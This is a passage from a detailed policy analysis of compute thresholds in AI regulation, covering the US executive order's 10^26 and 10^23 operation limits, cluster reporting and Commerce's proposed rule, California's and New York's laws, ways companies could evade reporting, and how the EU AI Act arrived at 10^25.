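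Officials gave the same reason when they presented the order. CIO Dive reported that a senior administration official told reporters the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and looked ahead to the next generation. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the same official added that it would not catch systems "trained by graduate students or even professors". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who attended a briefing before the release, likewise told Henshall that existing models would be below the threshold and the next generation of leading models would probably be above it.

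RAND's involvement in drafting the order is well documented, but its extent is disputed. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president to demand documents (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited Politico's reporting that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the thresholds. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

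The letter is partisan and mostly about alleged censorship, and it overstates how closely the order matches Alstott's testimony. Cruz claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott had asked for independent assessments of frontier models, modeled on federal reviews of rocket launches, and for the power to hold back models that failed. The order only asked developers for information. The shared number is better evidence of a connection between the testimony and the order than the shared policies are.

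The number did not necessarily start with Alstott. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists both 10^26 and 10^27 among proposals for a threshold above the training compute of models already in use, so the idea was not RAND's alone. The record does establish that the drafters aimed to exclude existing models and include their successors. Their reason for choosing 10^26 has to be inferred, but the inference is simple. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the most capable public model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, and 10^26 is the next power of ten, about five times higher.

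That margin was uncertain, because Understanding AI called the 2 × 10^25 figure a rumour and Epoch AI's error range for GPT-4 extends well past 10^26. Perhaps this is why the official began the remark about existing systems with "my understanding is". Whether the White House had firmer figures from the companies isn't public.

The forecast about the next generation, at least, can be checked. Henshall cites Epoch AI's finding that the compute used to train AI models had been doubling every six months. At that rate, the fivefold increase from GPT-4 to the threshold would have taken about 14 months. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, so the first model above the threshold would have appeared around May 2024. The first model that Epoch AI placed above it, Grok 3, came out in February 2025.

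The clearest defence of the number by a lawmaker came later, from Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's first attempt at such a law. In a letter quoted by ABC News, Wiener argued that a threshold at 10^26 leaves out many models that "lack the ability to cause critical harm". Developers had already tested the models then on the market for highly hazardous capabilities, he wrote. Wiener went further than the White House, whose officials had described which models the threshold would cover, by giving a reason why the rest could safely be exempt. That reason depends on the tests having been good, and it will no longer hold once better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

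### The biological threshold

No official seems to have given a reason for the figure of 10^23. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives a general reason for a lower threshold, which is that a model with a narrow subject can become dangerous with far less training than a general model needs. Researchers once set MegaSyn, a tool for designing drugs, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly.

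This example supports a lower threshold for specialised models, but not the one in the order. MegaSyn designs small molecules and does not learn from DNA or protein sequences, so the biological threshold would not have applied to it however much compute it had used. The article also expresses doubt that thresholds can work in every field. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute to train compared with a leading language model. In such fields, a threshold low enough to cover every model of concern might cover almost everyone.

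The order's reporting rules also fit poorly with its definition of dual-use foundation models. The definition required tens of billions of parameters, and many biological models have far fewer. It also required training on "broad data", which hardly describes data that is "primarily" biological sequences. Section 4.2(b) addressed this by applying the reporting duty to "any model" above the compute threshold, but section 4.2(a), which set out the duties, still referred to dual-use foundation models. A small laboratory with a large protein model could therefore have argued that it had nothing to report.

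ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, exceeded the biological threshold before the order was revoked. No model was known to have exceeded the general threshold by then. ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, which is about ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

### What 10^26 operations cost

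Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, turned the thresholds into money at 2024 prices. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed that a developer rents H100 chips at $2 an hour, trains in 8-bit numbers and achieves 40% utilisation. Each chip then performs 8 × 10^14 operations per second, or 2.88 × 10^18 per hour:

10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours

34.7 million × $2 ≈ $69 million

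Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster problems and "general screwups", which brings the cost of reaching the US threshold to $104 million. Reaching the European threshold, which is a tenth as many operations, costs $6.9 million, or $10.4 million with the allowance. Clark also estimated $119 million for 10^26 operations on the older A100, without the allowance, assuming 16-bit numbers, 60% utilisation and a price of 80 cents an hour per chip. Clark judged that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, and that many more had spent $10 million.

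Whether to include the allowance for failures depends on what counts as training, which the order doesn't define. A developer that wastes a third of its operations on abandoned runs crosses the threshold after spending $69 million if those runs count, or $104 million if they don't.

Clark's assumptions about speed were optimistic for the time. At the speed of Llama 3.1 405B's training run, which used 16-bit numbers, 10^26 operations would take 81 million H100 hours and cost $162 million at Clark's price. Those hours already include Meta's interruptions, so the estimate needs no further allowance for them.

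Chips and their prices have also changed since then. Specialist cloud companies rented out H100s for roughly $2 to $3 an hour in 2025, but large buyers negotiate their own terms and many leading developers own their chips, so there is no single current price. The table gives the cost of 10^26 operations at a range of hourly prices. It includes Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100 with about 2.25 times its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

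| Chip and pace | Chip-hours | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour | At $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit, 40% utilisation (Clark's case) | 34.7 million | $69 million | $104 million | $174 million |
| H100, 16-bit, at the pace of Llama 3.1 405B | 81 million | $162 million | $243 million | $406 million |
| B200, 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 15.4 million | $31 million | $46 million | $77 million |

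A B200 makes the threshold cheaper to reach only if it rents for less than 2.25 times the price of an H100, or less than $4.50 when an H100 rents for $2. These costs include only chip time, not salaries, data or the smaller experiments that come before a large run.

At Clark's rate, reaching the biological threshold of 10^23 operations would cost about $69,000, or $104,000 with the allowance for failures. A well-funded university laboratory could pay that. The official's assurance about graduate students and professors therefore held for the general threshold, but a professor with a grant might well have had to report under the biological one.

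### No known crossing before the revocation

No model was publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations while the order was in force. ABC News reported in September 2024 that no model on the market had done so, though some companies had probably started to build one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also identified no known model above the threshold.

The government may have known more than the public, because companies reported to the Commerce Department in confidence and had to report training in progress. xAI released Grok 3 four weeks after the revocation, so it had almost certainly done much of the training while the order still applied. If xAI expected the run to pass 10^26, it had to report the run to the department before anyone outside could have known that it had crossed the threshold.

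Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, ending the reporting duty just as models began to reach the 10^26 threshold. Days later, Executive Order 14179 directed agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", that set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to build this period into their release plans. The system applies to "covered frontier models", which are defined by their cyberattack and defence capabilities instead of their training compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump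 Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), agencies had until 1 August 2026 to develop a classified process for measuring those capabilities and to set the threshold.

The order must not be read as creating a mandatory licence, the Washington Examiner reports in *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. In *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects every leading developer to take part anyway, because he thinks refusing the president would be unwise. He also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who bet that officials were classifying the process to hide that they had failed to agree on anything "better than 10^26 flop".

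Ball was at least partly joking, but he also pointed out that, because of the secrecy in the 2026 order, researchers without a security clearance may not know whether the model they are training is covered. Under the old threshold, a developer could work out before training whether a model would exceed 10^26 operations.

### The number in state law

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as having "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny". By then the federal order had been revoked, but states were continuing to use the standard.

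California came first, with Senate Bill 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and to be able to shut a model down. The bill used the federal figure but added the condition that training cost more than $100 million. At Clark's $69 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26, so the cost condition would have been the harder one to meet. On A100s, 10^26 operations would cost $119 million, so the operation count would have been the harder condition. If the rental price of an H100 fell to $1, $100 million would buy 2.9 × 10^26 operations. The cost condition thus automatically raised the effective threshold as computation got cheaper. It did not address the opposite problem, that better algorithms make a model of any given size more capable.

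The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. One of his objections was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Investors had also criticised the threshold as arbitrary.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a point the federal order left open. The law drops the earlier bill's cost test and instead applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic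 risks. Smaller developers of frontier models still have to publish a report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

SB 53 replaces the vetoed bill's cost test with a revenue test, so different companies can avoid the rules. A rich company could have stayed outside the vetoed bill by training cheaply, but that doesn't work under SB 53. A young company with little revenue, however, can spend several hundred million dollars of investors' money on a model and still avoid SB 53's heaviest duties.

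New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like the vetoed Californian bill, that version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. It also had a separate rule for distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it to resemble SB 53. The agreed version keeps the 10^26 threshold, replaces the cost test with the $500 million revenue test, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The amendments set a start date of 1 January 2027.

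The Trump administration opposes both laws. A December 2025 executive order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) groups that order with others aimed at deregulation and state activity, in contrast to the June 2026 order on testing. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

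In June 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, complained that no federal law governed how companies build, test or release the most powerful AI systems. Ball agreed that Congress should act, and argued that frontier development is plainly interstate commerce, so a federal law should override state laws. Such a law could end the use of the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, or apply it nationwide.

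## The cluster reporting rule: 10^20 operations per second

Executive Order 14110 required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' existence, location and computing power to the Commerce Department. The duty applied to any company, individual or other organisation, even one that trained no models, so it covered cloud companies that only rent out chips. California and New York kept the order's threshold for models but not the one for hardware.

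The order's text, on the government publications site GovInfo, defines a reportable cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre, "transitively connected" by data centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI". The order doesn't give reasons for these conditions, so readers have to infer their purpose from what they exclude.

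### What the definition excludes

The first condition limited the count to one site. A company with thirty small data centres might own enough chips to exceed 10^20 operations per second in total, but each data centre counted separately under the order.

The second condition concerns how fast the machines can communicate. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange results constantly, and slow links leave them waiting. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Sending one copy takes 65 seconds at 100 Gbit/s, but almost two hours over a fast home connection of 1 Gbit/s. The condition therefore excludes ordinary office networks and volunteer projects such as Folding@home, which simulates proteins on people's home computers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics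 chips at its peak and passed 10^18 operations per second, about a hundredth of the order's threshold.

"Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster. Machines in a data centre mostly connect through switches, so without this word an owner could argue that only directly wired machines count together. Two halls in the same building joined only by a slower link would still be two clusters, which leaves owners a way around the rule. The order also doesn't specify whether the 100 Gbit/s applies to each cable, each machine or each chip.

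A cluster's "theoretical maximum" is the rated speed of its chips multiplied by their number. It does not depend on utilisation, so an owner could not avoid the reporting duty by leaving chips idle or running them inefficiently.

The words "for training AI" are harder to interpret. If they describe the cluster's purpose, a cluster bought to answer users' questions is exempt. But they directly follow "operations per second", so they fit better as a description of the speed. In that case, they exclude only speeds that a chip reaches in number formats too imprecise for training, and a cluster counts if it could train a model, whatever its owner uses it for.

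### How many chips reach the threshold

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,100 chips

Other formats give very different answers. The speed that Nvidia advertises for sparse arithmetic is twice the ordinary, dense one.

| H100 speed used | Operations per second, one chip | Chips needed for 10^20 | Total for 100,000 chips |
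|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 trillion | 101,100 | 9.9 × 10^19 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 trillion | 50,500 | 2.0 × 10^20 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 trillion | 25,300 | 4.0 × 10^20 |

The last column describes xAI's first cluster in Memphis. Its 100,000 H100s were 1% below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic, and about 1,100 more chips would have brought the cluster up to it. The cluster was at almost twice the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic.

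The 8-bit figure is probably the right one. The order's threshold is based on maximum speed, with no adjustment for precision, and 8-bit arithmetic is used to train AI. DeepSeek, for example, used it for much of V3's training. The sparse figure has a weaker case because ordinary training doesn't use sparse arithmetic. About 22,500 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are enough to reach the threshold in dense 8-bit arithmetic. Because the threshold is fixed, it covers clusters with fewer chips as chips get faster.

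At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold reaches the order's model threshold of 10^26 operations in about a month:

10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

But developers usually train their leading models for two to four months. Over 120 days at the same utilisation, a cluster of only 2.4 × 10^19 operations per second, about a quarter of the reportable size, also reaches 10^26 operations. The cluster threshold therefore missed many clusters that could train a reportable model at a normal pace.

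Some proposals for international AI agreements set much lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce such agreements, lists two that would require licences from 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, and a third that would start monitoring at 16 H100s. Those proposals aim to restrict AI development, whereas the order only required owners to report information.

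### What Commerce proposed to change

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. It would have replaced the order's interim definition and set up a regular reporting cycle. The bureau already had some information from a mandatory survey it had sent to known developers in January.

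| Part of the cluster definition | Executive order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Single data centre | No such condition |
| Networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical maximum | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Sparse arithmetic | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| A multiplication followed by an addition | Not mentioned | Counts as two operations |

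The bureau gave no reasons for the first four changes. It described the last as consistent with industry conventions.

The higher networking figure may reflect newer equipment. Nvidia's A100 servers typically had 200 Gbit/s links between machines and its H100 servers 400 Gbit/s, so a threshold of 300 Gbit/s would separate the two generations if it applied to each link. Excluding A100 clusters would have made little difference in practice, since reaching 10^20 operations per second would take about 320,000 A100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) described the new cluster threshold as higher than the order's because of the networking figure. But dropping the single-site condition made the definition broader, because several data centres with fast enough links between them could count as one cluster.

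Excluding sparse arithmetic removed the lowest chip count in the H100 table and left a minimum of about 50,500 chips. The rule did not specify whether to use 8-bit or 16-bit speeds, so xAI could still have argued that its cluster fell just short at 16-bit. The rule did count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so owners could not halve a cluster's rated speed by counting the pair as one.

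For models, the bureau kept the figure of 10^26 but applied it to any training "run", and left models trained on biological data to a separate survey. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. This definition filled a gap in the order, but applying the threshold to single runs created another. If a company pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tuned it with 2 × 10^25, the total would have passed the threshold, but neither run would have.

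### The reporting cycle

Anyone above a threshold, or planning to cross one within six months, would have had to email the bureau every quarter, by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions and allowed 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

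The questions had to cover at least four topics:

- training plans and the security of the training process
- ownership and protection of the model's weights
- results of red-team tests
- other matters of safety, reliability or national security

None of these mentions clusters. The bureau's explanation of the rule repeats the order's demand for each cluster's location and total computing power, but the regulation itself requires neither. The bureau could have added such questions, since the list was only a minimum. In its comment on the proposal, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) asked for a fifth topic covering the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters. It wanted owners to list their chips by type and number, describe the links between them, and report power use and planned expansions.

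Clusters that already existed posed another problem. The order covered anyone who "possesses" one, but the proposed regulation covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one, which describes an event. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) complained that the duties for a cluster already reported and still running were unclear, and suggested that owners should only have to confirm that nothing had changed. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, asked for guidance on the same point.

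The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The lower bound of zero is odd because xAI's cluster had been running for about two months and was well above the cluster threshold in 8-bit arithmetic. The bureau may have been counting 16-bit operations, or it may have avoided disclosing what companies had told it. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies. Both trade groups called this estimate far too low and asked for reports once or twice a year. MIRI wanted quarterly reports to continue, with extra ones for unexpected developments, such as a decision to start a very large run just after a filing.

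Both trade groups asked the bureau to make companies count operations consistently, citing principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. CCIA also found the definition of a training run unclear and wanted a list of exempt activities. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, objected to compute thresholds and proposed measuring performance instead. MIRI accepted compute as the best measure available but expected the thresholds to need lowering as algorithms improved.

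Comments closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The bureau never issued a final rule, and Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 removed one of the proposal's legal bases. FR Tracker, a site that follows federal rulemaking, lists the rule as proposed. The AI Act has no comparable duty to report clusters.

### Checking declared runs and finding undeclared ones

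A model threshold depends on developers reporting their own training runs. If a company doesn't report a run, or underreports its FLOP, the government needs another source of information, and a list of large clusters is one of the few available.

Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the architecture-based and hardware-based estimates for a run that a company has declared. Suppose a company reports 8 × 10^25 operations, calculated from parameters and tokens, and says that the run took 80 million H100 hours. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, those hours correspond to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold, while the reported figure is below it. Lower utilisation could explain the gap, because at 28% the same hours would give 8 × 10^25. If the run had taken 200 million hours, the hardware estimate at 40% would be 2.8 × 10^26, and the company would need to explain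 the difference. The comparison can therefore reveal a large error but cannot settle a case near the threshold.

It also relies on the company for both sets of figures, and a dishonest company could make them match. A cloud provider's records are harder to falsify because the provider keeps them for billing. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a comment for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, proposed several such cross-checks. Developers would report which hardware they used, cloud companies would report the type and number of chips in their data centres, and chip-makers would report large sales and the buyers' identities. The government could then spot a company that bought 60,000 chips but reported no cluster. Chaudhry's register would have used the order's original cluster definition, including the single-site condition.

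Such records cover only the United States unless other countries collect them too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended in its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* working with allies on common rules for identifying cloud customers.

A register also depends on owners declaring their clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten examined whether governments could find undeclared ones. Sites with at least 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building of their size. One program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge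 that the 10,000-chip limit comes from a single analysis.

By that standard, a cluster at the order's cluster threshold should be easy to find, because it would contain at least five times as many H100s as the smallest site that satellites reliably detect. But at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s would reach the American training threshold of 10^26 operations in about 293 days and the European threshold of 10^25 in about 29 days. Satellites are a reasonable check on runs at the American threshold, because smaller clusters would take most of a year or longer. A European regulator would have to worry about sites too small to recognise, because 3,000 H100s could reach 10^25 in a little over three months.

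Sales records cover more chips than satellite images do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total. Most of the untraced chips probably belong to smaller known companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million are truly unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could therefore contain at most roughly a million chips. That is about ten times the number of H100s needed to reach the order's threshold at 16-bit precision, though a cluster anywhere near that size would be very hard to conceal.

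### Training across several sites

Developers no longer need to keep all the chips for a training run in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, according to Kryś and colleagues, who expect electricity shortages to push more companies to do so.

The usual technique is data parallelism, in which each site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. The sites then combine their changes so that all copies match again, and repeat. In ordinary training the copies synchronise so often that they need extremely fast links. Newer algorithms let each copy train for much longer between synchronisations, which can reduce communication by a factor of up to about 500.

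Suppose a company had 40,000 H100s at each of three sites. Each site could perform 7.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so none would have been reportable under the order. Together they could perform 2.4 × 10^20. Even in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the three sites would have reached the model threshold of 10^26 operations in about 24 days. The company would still have had to report the model, because that threshold did not depend on where training took place. But if the company had failed to report it, the government would have had no cluster reports to make it suspicious.

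The 2024 proposal would have partly closed this gap by dropping the single-site condition. The three sites would have counted as one cluster if links of over 300 Gbit/s joined them, which fibre-optic cables can provide. It is less certain that a cable between cities would count as "data center networking", the regulation's term, though the bureau's own summary uses only the word "networking". A company could also have used slower links with one of the newer algorithms, and the networking condition would then have excluded the kind of multi-site training that is hardest to detect.

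Someone trying to avoid attention could go further and split a training run among several cloud providers, each of which would see only an ordinary-sized customer. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after "structuring", the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay below reporting limits. Providers might recognise it from the volume and destination of the data the customer's machines exchange, but only if they share information with each other. Even then, the pattern can be faint, as when the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on chips on different continents and the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. MIRI anticipated part of the problem in its comment, asking that cloud companies also report significant customers below the threshold.

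Researchers disagree about how soon distributed training will matter at the largest scale. Most monitoring proposals assume that leading developers train in a few identifiable data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this assumption "increasingly fragile" and warns that if distributed training keeps growing, the ability to detect large runs physically could erode within a decade. Kryś and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that a distributed run needs as many chips as any other and that the companies with the most chips can adopt the new algorithms too. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and about a trillion training tokens, for roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the American threshold. Training across a company's own large sites is already practical for leading models, so it is the more urgent gap in cluster reporting. Those sites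 are also big enough for satellites to find.

### Clusters that mostly run finished models

A cluster report includes the cluster's location and total computing power, but not what the chips are used for. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, a cluster at the threshold performs about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If its owner declares one training run of 1.2 × 10^26, the remaining 1.9 × 10^26 may have been used for inference (running finished models to answer requests), hundreds of small experiments, or a second large run that the owner didn't declare.

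The networking condition excludes some inference clusters, because a finished model often fits on one machine or a few, and machines handling separate requests exchange little data. But many owners buy hardware that can do both training and inference, and switch it between the two as demand changes.

MIRI therefore wanted owners to report how much of each cluster's time went to training, inference and work unrelated to AI. It accepted that cloud companies would have to know what their customers were doing. Counting chip-hours would no longer be enough, and the simplicity of that count is part of what makes compute attractive to regulators. The split is also hard to verify from outside, particularly because reinforcement learning consists largely of having a model generate answers, which looks much like inference.

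Employees can often tell whether a company's report is accurate. Chaudhry proposed a confidential channel for workers at AI companies to contact the bureau, partly in case their company's report was misleading. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, recommended a voluntary route open to outside parties as well in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. Erben and colleagues list whistleblower protection as one way to check compliance in Europe. A large training run needs engineers for months, so a company would have trouble hiding it from its own staff. A small team renting chips under several names would have fewer people who could report it.

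## The 10^25 threshold in the EU AI Act

Less than six weeks after President Biden signed the US executive order, EU negotiators agreed on an AI Act with a threshold a tenth as high. Their drafts show that they started from the American figure and lowered it in the last days before the deal, but contain no explanation for the change.

### How 10^26 became 10^25

The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI and asked little of the companies that supplied the underlying models. ChatGPT appeared days before the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position in December 2022. The European Parliament settled its position the following June, so it had time to react to ChatGPT. Its text had no compute threshold. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis from the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, Parliament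 wanted all developers of foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks.

In the trilogues, the final talks between the three EU institutions, negotiators moved towards two tiers, with light duties for all such models and heavier ones for the most powerful. France, Germany and Italy then objected to any binding rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes this to pressure from their domestic AI companies and says that the three governments preferred a code of conduct. Mangin's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, said in mid-November that leaving the matter to later legislation might break the deadlock, though he didn't want that. France still wanted "regulated self-regulation" when the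 EU ambassadors met on 1 December, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). The three governments were therefore arguing about whether to have binding rules, and there is no record of them asking for a particular compute threshold.

The Spanish government, which was chairing the Council, had sent the ambassadors a compromise text on 28 November. This text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), set the threshold at 10^26. It also included a second test, under which a model was presumed to have a significant impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users had access to it. By 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) had a threshold of 10^25 and no longer included the business-user test in its classification rule.

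| Provision | Draft of 28 November | Draft of 6 December | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| What counts | "Amount" of compute | "Cumulative amount" | "Cumulative amount" |
| 10,000 business users | Enough to classify a model | Not in the classification rule | One of several criteria for designation |
| Changing the threshold | Commission may, by implementing act | Commission may, by delegated act | Commission must when necessary, by delegated act |
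| Provider notifies | Within two weeks of crossing | Also once it knows that it will cross | Same as 6 December |

The most likely reason for the lower number is that no existing model would have reached 10^26. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations and Google's Gemini Ultra, announced that same week, at 5 × 10^25. Under the November draft, popular models could still have qualified through their number of business users. Without that test, a threshold of 10^26 would have left the systemic-risk class empty when the law was agreed, unless the Commission designated a model itself. The lower threshold and the removal of the business-user test appear in the same draft, which fits this explanation, but no negotiator has confirmed it on record.

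In its later published questions and answers, the European Commission writes that the threshold is meant to capture "the most advanced models", but doesn't show how it arrived at 10^25. According to the editors' note in Erben and colleagues, the Joint Research Centre began its internal study of this part of the Act only after the political agreement, so that study can't have been the basis for the number.

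*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* connects the idea to a prominent paper from July 2023, which suggested that any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, "for example 10^26 FLOP", might be dangerous enough to regulate. That suggestion may explain the first draft, but it doesn't explain why the negotiators went lower. The same analysis reports that they discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. The lowest would have covered almost anyone, because 10^21 operations cost about $690 at Clark's 2024 prices for chip time.

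### Who wanted a lower threshold

The clearest demands for a lower threshold came from outside the negotiations. The non-profit The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that Parliament's stricter rules would cost developers 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. On that basis, it recommended stricter binding duties from 10^24 FLOP.

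Two days after the deal, the law professor Philipp Hacker made a similar case in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023). He wrote that only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and "perhaps one or two other models" exceeded 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^24 would also have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which Hacker thought already posed systemic risks. He urged the Commission to lower the threshold by delegated act. He also recommended banning the release of weights for strong models at around 10^23 FLOP, because users who have a copy can remove the safety training.

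By contrast, Clark predicted in March 2024 that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had anticipated, and guessed that the French company Mistral had already passed 10^25 FLOP with Mistral Large. His forecast of rapid growth proved more accurate, at least for the number of models.

### Capabilities are the test, compute the presumption

Article 51(1) classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Point (a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools such as benchmarks. Point (b) covers models that the Commission decides have equivalent capabilities or impact. The compute threshold is in Article 51(2), which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP satisfies point (a).

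High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model, while the compute threshold stays fixed. Llama 3.1 405B was among the strongest public models when Meta released it in July 2024 and was far behind by late 2026, but its 3.8 × 10^25 training operations still trigger the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities.

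The Commission accepts in its questions and answers that the models in the class may change as the best models improve and society adapts to them. But the Act does not provide well for models to leave it. Under the AI Act Service Desk's text of Article 52, providers can request a reassessment if the Commission designated their model. The article gives no matching right to a provider whose model qualified through the presumption and has since fallen behind. That provider can submit arguments with its notification, when the model is new and probably compares best with its rivals.

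A model can also satisfy point (a) without passing 10^25 FLOP. Read literally, Article 52 requires the provider of such a model to notify the Commission too, but few are likely to do so on their own initiative, since no official benchmark score defines where high-impact capabilities begin. In practice, the provider has to show that a model above 10^25 FLOP doesn't belong in the class, while the Commission has to show that a model below the threshold does.

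### Rebutting the presumption

The drafters took the rebuttal procedure from the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that imposes extra duties on the largest online platforms. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* contrasts this with the Digital Services Act, under which a platform that disputes its classification must go to court. The paper suggests that negotiators allowed a rebuttal because so little was known about which systemic risks are specific to very capable models.

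Companies have made similar arguments under the gatekeeper rules, with mixed results. In February 2024, after an investigation, the Commission agreed with Apple and Microsoft that four of their services, including iMessage and Bing, should not be designated despite meeting the numerical thresholds. It had rejected similar arguments from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in September 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in July 2024. However, platforms can point to countable facts such as users and market share, while an AI provider has to prove claims about its model's capabilities or the absence of risks.

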